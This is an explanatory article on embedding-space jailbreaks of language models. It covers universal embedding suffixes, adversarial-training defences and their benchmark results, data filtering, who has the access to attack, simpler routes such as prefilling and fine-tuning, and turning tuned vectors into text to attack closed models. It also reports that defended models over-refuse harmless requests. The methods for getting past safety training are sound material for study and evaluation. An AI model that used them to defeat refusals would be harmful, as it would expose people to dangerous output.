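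The table shows success rates on 40 HarmBench requests and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered, all in per cent.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
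| Gemma, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Training on small shifts in embedding space helps a great deal against GCG, an attack the models never saw in training. Its protection against PAIR ranges from complete to almost none.

The harmless requests imitate the style of the harmful ones, for example "Tell me a story" or "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". R2D2's version of Zephyr, another open-weight model, answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?", which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse commands. Standard benchmarks don't detect this because they usually leave out the chat markers that trigger a model's chat behaviour. With the markers included, the original Zephyr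 refused none of 5,700 exam questions, while R2D2's version refused 308 and a version trained on embedding attacks refused 217.

Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the preference training without the attacks to find out whether they were necessary. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With attacks, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma, and even a single attack step per example lowered it by 62.5 points. The improvement in this experiment clearly came from the attacks, but another study found that ordinary training on refusals can also help considerably.

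That study is *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 3 with toward and away losses but no attacks, and GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9%. Their loss, data and model all differed from the other study's, so the two studies' results can both be right. Adding attacks to the training lowered the rate further, to 0.9%.

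### Attacking the layers inside the model

Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding attacks with latent adversarial training, which changes the model's internal values at several layers during training. They made changes at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each. They hoped this would remove the unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than training on changes to the input, because later layers represent more abstract features.

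On Llama 3, prefilling succeeded on 48.8% of requests before the training and 6.8% after. PAIR's success rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

All of these tests used text attacks or prefilling. Sheshadri and colleagues trained against changes to the embeddings and internal values, but did not report how the finished models performed against either. They also found prompts by hand that still worked against them.

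### Why a small limit doesn't protect against a large change

Training within a small limit does not penalise bad behaviour outside it. Suppose that the log-odds of the maths tutor starting the soup recipe are 60d − m, where d is how far an attacker moves the vectors in the most damaging direction and m is the tutor's resistance. Before training, m is 5, so the probability of a recipe at the training limit of d = 0.05 is 12%. Training raises m to 10, which cuts that probability to 0.1%, but at d = 0.3 the probability is still 99.97%. Training moves the point where the recipe becomes more likely than not only from d = 0.08 to d = 0.17.

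Real models are far more complicated, but the measurements follow this pattern. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained resisted embedding attacks better than the originals when the attacks stayed within the limit used in training. Without a limit, the loss fell to zero on all the models, though this doesn't show how often the full answers were harmful.

Zou and colleagues ran an embedding attack on a Mistral model trained with R2D2. The attack drew harmful answers to 46.3% of requests, compared with 92.1% for ordinary Mistral. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because this attack later proved too weak to test circuit breaking.

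Besides differing in size from the training attack, an embedding suffix adds new positions to the input, which may affect the model in ways that shifting the existing embeddings does not. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones. That protection may not extend to embedding suffixes whose vectors can take any value.

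In 2026, Hu and colleagues removed the limit on how far the vectors could move during training and restricted the attack only by its number of steps. The number of steps still limits the distance in practice, and an attacker can always take more steps than were used in training. Hu and colleagues reported results only for text attacks, so it isn't clear how much the change helped against unlimited embedding attacks.

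### Newer forms of adversarial training

Models trained on embedding attacks remain weak against rewording, and recent work has concentrated on this problem instead. *MixAT* (2025) describes a method that first rewrites each harmful request persuasively, then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten version. This centres the small region of permitted shifts closer to real attacks.

The researchers tested seven kinds of text input, from plain requests to GCG, and counted an attack as successful if any of the seven worked on a request. On Llama 3, the attack success rate was 90% without a defence, 82.5% with CAT and 25% with MixAT. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, the rates were 100%, 82.5% and 7.5%. Each test used 40 requests. Training Llama 3 with MixAT cost about $22, compared with $32 for CAT on the same kind of hardware.

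The improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. XSTest measures this with requests that can look harmful, such as innocent questions containing an alarming word. The original Llama 3 answered 98% of them, the MixAT version 40% and CAT 48%.

Hu and colleagues looked for training requests more systematically. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write requests that would naturally come before a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective and ran embedding attacks on those during training. They compared this method, DAT, with earlier defences on Llama 3, using 100 new behaviours. The Best-of-N attack tries many random variations of a request, and the inpainting attack uses requests written by a diffusion model. All figures are in per cent.

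| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Circuit breaking's training data included XSTest, so its score on that test isn't a fair comparison. The baseline score also differs from the 98% in the MixAT study, so the two studies must have scored the test differently.

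DAT has by far the lowest overall rate, but almost all of its advantage comes from inpainting, which generates requests in the same way as DAT's training data. CAT did about as well on the other attacks. The comparison shows that training on natural-sounding requests protects against similar requests, but it is weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated requests without the embedding attacks, the success rate of GCG rose from 8% to 20% and that of Best-of-N from 0% to 88%.

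*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes a further change to adversarial training, WARDEN, which gives more weight to the training examples on which the attack does the most damage and leaves the embedding attack unchanged. This could make training less likely to miss a few very vulnerable requests, but it doesn't by itself address unlimited changes to the embeddings.

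None of the adversarial training studies includes a universal embedding suffix among its main tests. The only results for universal suffixes against defended models come from tests of circuit breaking.

### Removing the knowledge

All of these methods try to stop a model from using information it learned in training. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. If the maths tutor had been trained without any recipes, a suffix could still make it start with "Sure", but the soup recipe that followed would be a bad guess.

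Filtering differs from unlearning, which a few steps of fine-tuning can often reverse. If the filtering works, the weights contain no recipe for a suffix to extract. A suffix could still force the tutor to output one, but only if the attacker already had the text.

The defence works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can learn to write an insulting letter or a fraudulent email from ordinary text. Removing too much would also damage legitimate uses, because a model trained without any biology can't help a biology student. A capable model might also infer some of the missing information from related material that the developer left in the training data.

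An attacker with the weights can also supply the missing texts by fine-tuning the model on them, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged for gpt-oss, or by including them in the request. But the attacker would first have to find them, while getting past a refusal with an embedding suffix takes only the weights and some computation.

To test filtering, researchers could train one model on filtered data and another on the full data, then compare them as the two tutors were compared in the unlearning example. If the filtering worked, both models might comply equally often, but only the one trained on the full data would often answer correctly.

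## Who could carry out this attack, and why would they choose it?

Anyone who can run a model from its weights can attack it with an embedding suffix, while someone who can only type into a chat window can't. It's less clear why anyone would choose this method, because people who hold the weights have simpler ways to stop a model from refusing.

### Four kinds of access

An attacker needs gradients to tune the vectors, and a way to feed the finished vectors into the model. These two steps can happen on different computers.

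| Access | Gradients | Feeding in vectors | Is the attack possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware and the code to run the model |
| Server that accepts embeddings | Only from a separate copy of the model | Yes | Yes, for someone who has such a copy |
| Service that accepts only text | Only from a separate copy of the model | No | No, unless the attacker first turns the vectors into text |

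An attacker who has downloaded the weights can run everything on their own computer, where the developer can't see the requests or filter the answers. Schwinn and colleagues mostly attacked models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four graphics processors with 40 GB of memory each. They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and succeeded on every request.

The largest open-weight models are much harder to attack because of their size. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a good gaming card. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the "3T class", so it has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill nineteen 80 GB graphics processors, and computing gradients takes additional memory. A company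 or a well-funded criminal group could rent that much hardware, but few hobbyists could.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in a similar position, but may also need the code that runs the model, because its design isn't public. The company's filters run on its own servers, so they wouldn't protect the stolen copy. Theft would also give the attacker a more capable model than any available for download.

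Some servers accept embeddings as an ordinary product feature. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for the language model server software vLLM, explains how users can send vectors in place of text. In a chat request, the vectors can go before or after the text in any message, so a suffix could follow an ordinary typed request. The feature is off by default, and the page advises operators to turn it on only for trusted users. The warning is about vectors of the wrong shape, which may crash the server, not about safety training.

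NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the same feature as a way to protect privacy, because users can convert sensitive text into vectors before sending it. The operator must turn it on here too. When users send vectors, a text filter on the server has no text to check. The operator could reject any vector that doesn't match a row in the model's embedding table. That would block free vectors, but it would also block the custom embeddings that NVIDIA lists among the feature's uses and reveal the text that users wanted to hide.

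These servers return text but not gradients, so an attacker still has to tune the suffix elsewhere. If the server runs an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker can tune the suffix on a downloaded copy. If the operator has fine-tuned the model privately, a suffix tuned on the public version might still work, since the two versions probably have similar embeddings, but the attacker would have to test this.

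Without a copy of the model, the attacker could try to estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and measuring how the output probabilities change. With five vectors of length 4,096, that would take more than 20,000 requests per step.

### What is at stake in late 2026

The models that people can download are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Raschka notes that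 companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is larger.

If this pattern continues, an ability that appears in a closed model today will be available in a downloadable one within about three to six months.

Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by removing material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3.

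A suffix could only help an attacker use skills the model still has, and only for requests the model would otherwise refuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. The first question for a task like this is whether the model refuses it at all.

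### Why an attacker might choose a suffix

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues argued that people could do much of the harm possible with a language model by running one themselves. Their examples include spreading dangerous knowledge and running bots that reply to real people on social media. Someone who wants thousands of such posts can generate them at home, and in 2024 Schwinn and colleagues added that consumer hardware is enough. They also said that embedding attacks remove a model's safety training more efficiently than fine-tuning.

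They base this on the comparison with fine-tuning on Llama 2, in which the universal suffix did as well after 9 iterations as fine-tuning did after 50. They also found that answers were more toxic under the attack than after fine-tuning.

The suffix did slightly better than the fine-tuning after 20 iterations, at 91.6% against 88.8%, but the difference is only about two requests if the test set had around 80. The suffix also had an advantage because its training requests came from the same collection as the test requests, while the fine-tuning used a separate set of conversations published by the AI company Anthropic.

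Nine iterations of the universal attack also don't necessarily take less computation than 50 iterations of fine-tuning, since that depends on the batch size. Each full step of the attack uses every training request, so nine steps with 80 requests process 720 examples. Fine-tuning for 50 iterations in batches of 16, for example, would process 800.

Schwinn and colleagues report that the attack needed "significantly less memory (25%)" than fine-tuning, which could mean either a quarter as much or a quarter less. The fine-tuning method already saved memory by training a small set of added weights and compressing the rest. Both methods also have to run the whole model forwards and backwards, which limits how much memory a suffix can save.

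They also say that the attack needs no training data and no examples of toxic behaviour. A universal suffix does need a set of requests and target openings, but the attacker doesn't have to find or write complete harmful answers. Fine-tuning doesn't always need harmful answers either. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless point-by-point answers, and it then complied with most harmful requests.

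Unlike an attack that modifies the model, a suffix leaves the weights unchanged, so a check that the model's files are intact would find nothing wrong. The same copy of the model behaves normally without the suffix and complies with harmful requests when it is added. A suffix is also easy to share. Twenty vectors for Llama 2 take up about 160 KB, compared with about 14 GB for a full modified copy of the model.

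### Simpler ways to get the same result

Beyer and colleagues call embedding attacks "impractical for real-world attacks", even though two of the four authors, Leo Schwinn and Stephan Günnemann, also worked on the 2024 paper that presents them as a threat. The later paper's comment refers to the usual threat model, in which the attacker can only send text and can't see inside the model, whereas the 2024 paper is about attackers who have the weights.

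There is a separate objection that applies even to people with the weights, which is that they have other options.

| Method | What the attacker has to compute | What changes | Would it work on a text-only service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal embedding suffix | Gradients for a set of requests | The input | No |
| Fine-tuning | Gradients for a set of example answers | The weights | Only if the service offers fine-tuning |
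| Removing the refusal direction | Averages of internal values | The internal values or the weights | No |
| Prefilling | Nothing | The start of the answer | Only if the service allows it |

Prefilling takes the least effort, since the attacker only has to write a few words. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, it took about one second per request, compared with about five for an embedding attack. They consider it realistic even against some hosted models, because some companies let users write the start of the model's answer. Their example, from early 2025, is Anthropic's Claude models.

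Prefilling can also be as effective as an embedding attack. On the original Mistral and Llama 3, it succeeded slightly more often than the embedding attack Zou and colleagues used to test circuit breaking. Better embedding attacks later reached a 100% success rate, but someone who only wants answers from an ordinary model gains little from the extra work.

Fine-tuning the model or removing its refusal direction takes more work at the start, but the attacker then has a model that complies without anything added to the request. In experiments by Che and colleagues, sixteen steps of fine-tuning reversed most unlearning methods. The attacker can also publish the modified model, and other people then only need to know how to download and run it.

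An embedding suffix is more attractive when simpler methods fail. Circuit breaking, for example, stopped nearly all prefilling attacks but not the improved embedding attack. An attacker facing a model defended this way might choose a suffix, though fine-tuning would remain an alternative.

The other possible use is on a server where outside users can send embeddings but can't change the weights. Even there, an attacker may not need a suffix. In one of the two interfaces that vLLM documents, anyone who sends embeddings has to supply the whole formatted conversation, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the speakers. An attacker could leave out the operator's system prompt and write the start of the answer themselves, without tuning any vectors.

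Neither of the papers that present the attack as a threat bases its argument on a real case of misuse. Misuse would be hard to detect, because the attack can run on a private computer and the harmful text looks the same as text from a fine-tuned or prefilled model. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that people rarely use the method.

### Turning the vectors into text

To attack a text-only service, someone would have to turn the vectors into words. Rounding each vector to the nearest token doesn't work well, but several studies have tried other methods, with partial success.

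| Study | Models tested | Success rate, % | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues (2024) | Llama 2 | 43.6 | HarmBench's classifier |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Three open models not used in tuning | 32–59 | GPT-3.5 |
| *LARGO* (2025) | Three small open models | 42–86 | Keywords |
| Wu and colleagues (2026) | Three closed models | 16–44 | An automated judge |

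The 43.6% figure comes from trying 200 texts per request, and a single success was probably enough for a request to count. If each text had an independent 0.3% chance of working, at least one of the 200 would work on about 45% of requests, so the result doesn't mean that any one text was effective. Schwinn and colleagues think it indicates that embedding attacks could lead to attacks on closed models, but they tested this only on Llama 2.

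In *ASETF*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tuned vectors on Llama 2 and Vicuna, recovered text from them, and tested that text on three other models. It succeeded 59% of the time on a larger version of Vicuna, 32% on a larger version of Llama 2 and 39% on ChatGLM3, an unrelated model. GCG's text suffixes succeeded 36%, 17% and 28% of the time, respectively. Each of these suffixes was made for a single request. When Wang and colleagues recovered one suffix for 25 requests, it worked 67% of the time on Llama 2 and 75% on Vicuna, but it was tuned on those models, and the test may have included the same 25 requests.

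Defenders can also change a text prompt before the model processes it. In one test, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the whole prompt before passing it to Llama 2, and the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 37%.

The highest success rates, reported in *LARGO*, depend on a lenient judge, which counted an answer as a success if it contained keywords from the request and no refusal phrase. One published answer about robbing a bank advises the reader to be patient.

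*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attack's success rate drops when its tuned vectors are converted to text. Across six comparisons, the average fell from 37.1% with the vectors to 30.3% with the recovered text. The vectors were tuned separately for each request, so these results don't show how large the drop would be for universal suffixes.

They also tuned vectors on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried the recovered text on three closed models from 2025. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 16.1% and 25.5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23.4% and 35.6% to GPT-4.1, and 28.9% and 43.5% to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

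It's hard to tell how much the vectors contributed to these results, because Wu and colleagues started from prompts that were already designed to get past refusals. On eleven open models, those prompts succeeded 15.7% to 39.6% of the time before any tuning. The main text gives no such baseline for the closed models. On Llama 3.1, the starting prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time, and the two versions of the recovered text succeeded 34.1% and 48.3% of the time. If those rates are comparable, tuning on a different model did help.

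An embedding attack can be one step in making a text attack, and the resulting text sometimes works on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. But the text loses much of the power of unconstrained vectors. Attackers can also use other text attacks, some of which, such as PAIR, don't need any model's weights.

### Will attackers use it, and is it a fair test?

The dispute over realism combines the claim that attackers will use embedding suffixes with the claim that a suffix is a fair stress test for a model whose weights an attacker might hold. These claims need different evidence. Schwinn and colleagues mention using the attack both to produce harmful output from open models and to investigate how robust models are. Beyer and colleagues reject it as a practical threat in the usual text-only setting but, without contradiction, use it to estimate how well models resist other attacks.

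The evidence that attackers would choose this attack is weak. The attack is feasible, and the published code makes it easier, but an attacker's choice also depends on the alternatives. Most people who want harmful answers from an ordinary open-weight model would probably find it easier to prefill the answer or download a modified copy. Better evidence would be people sharing tuned vectors, or investigators recovering them from an attacker's computer.

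The second claim doesn't depend on what attackers prefer. Suppose the school publishes the weights of its maths tutor, and a universal suffix makes the tutor give correct recipes for most held-out requests. The school then knows that the tutor can still produce recipes and that it can't rely on the tutor's refusals to stop someone who has the weights. This is true even if every pupil who wants a recipe uses prefilling instead.

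For a model with ordinary safety training, the embedding attack is largely redundant, because prefilling gives the same answer in a fifth of the time. The embedding attack is more informative for a model that has been hardened against simple attacks, as the tests of circuit breaking showed.

A result's importance also depends on who can get the weights. If the school keeps them on its own server and accepts only text, pupils can't use the suffix, and a successful attack mainly shows what could happen if the weights leaked. The school would learn more about whether pupils could get past the model's safeguards by testing reworded requests and multi-turn conversations. If it publishes the weights, it should test embedding suffixes and fine-tuning before release, because it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.
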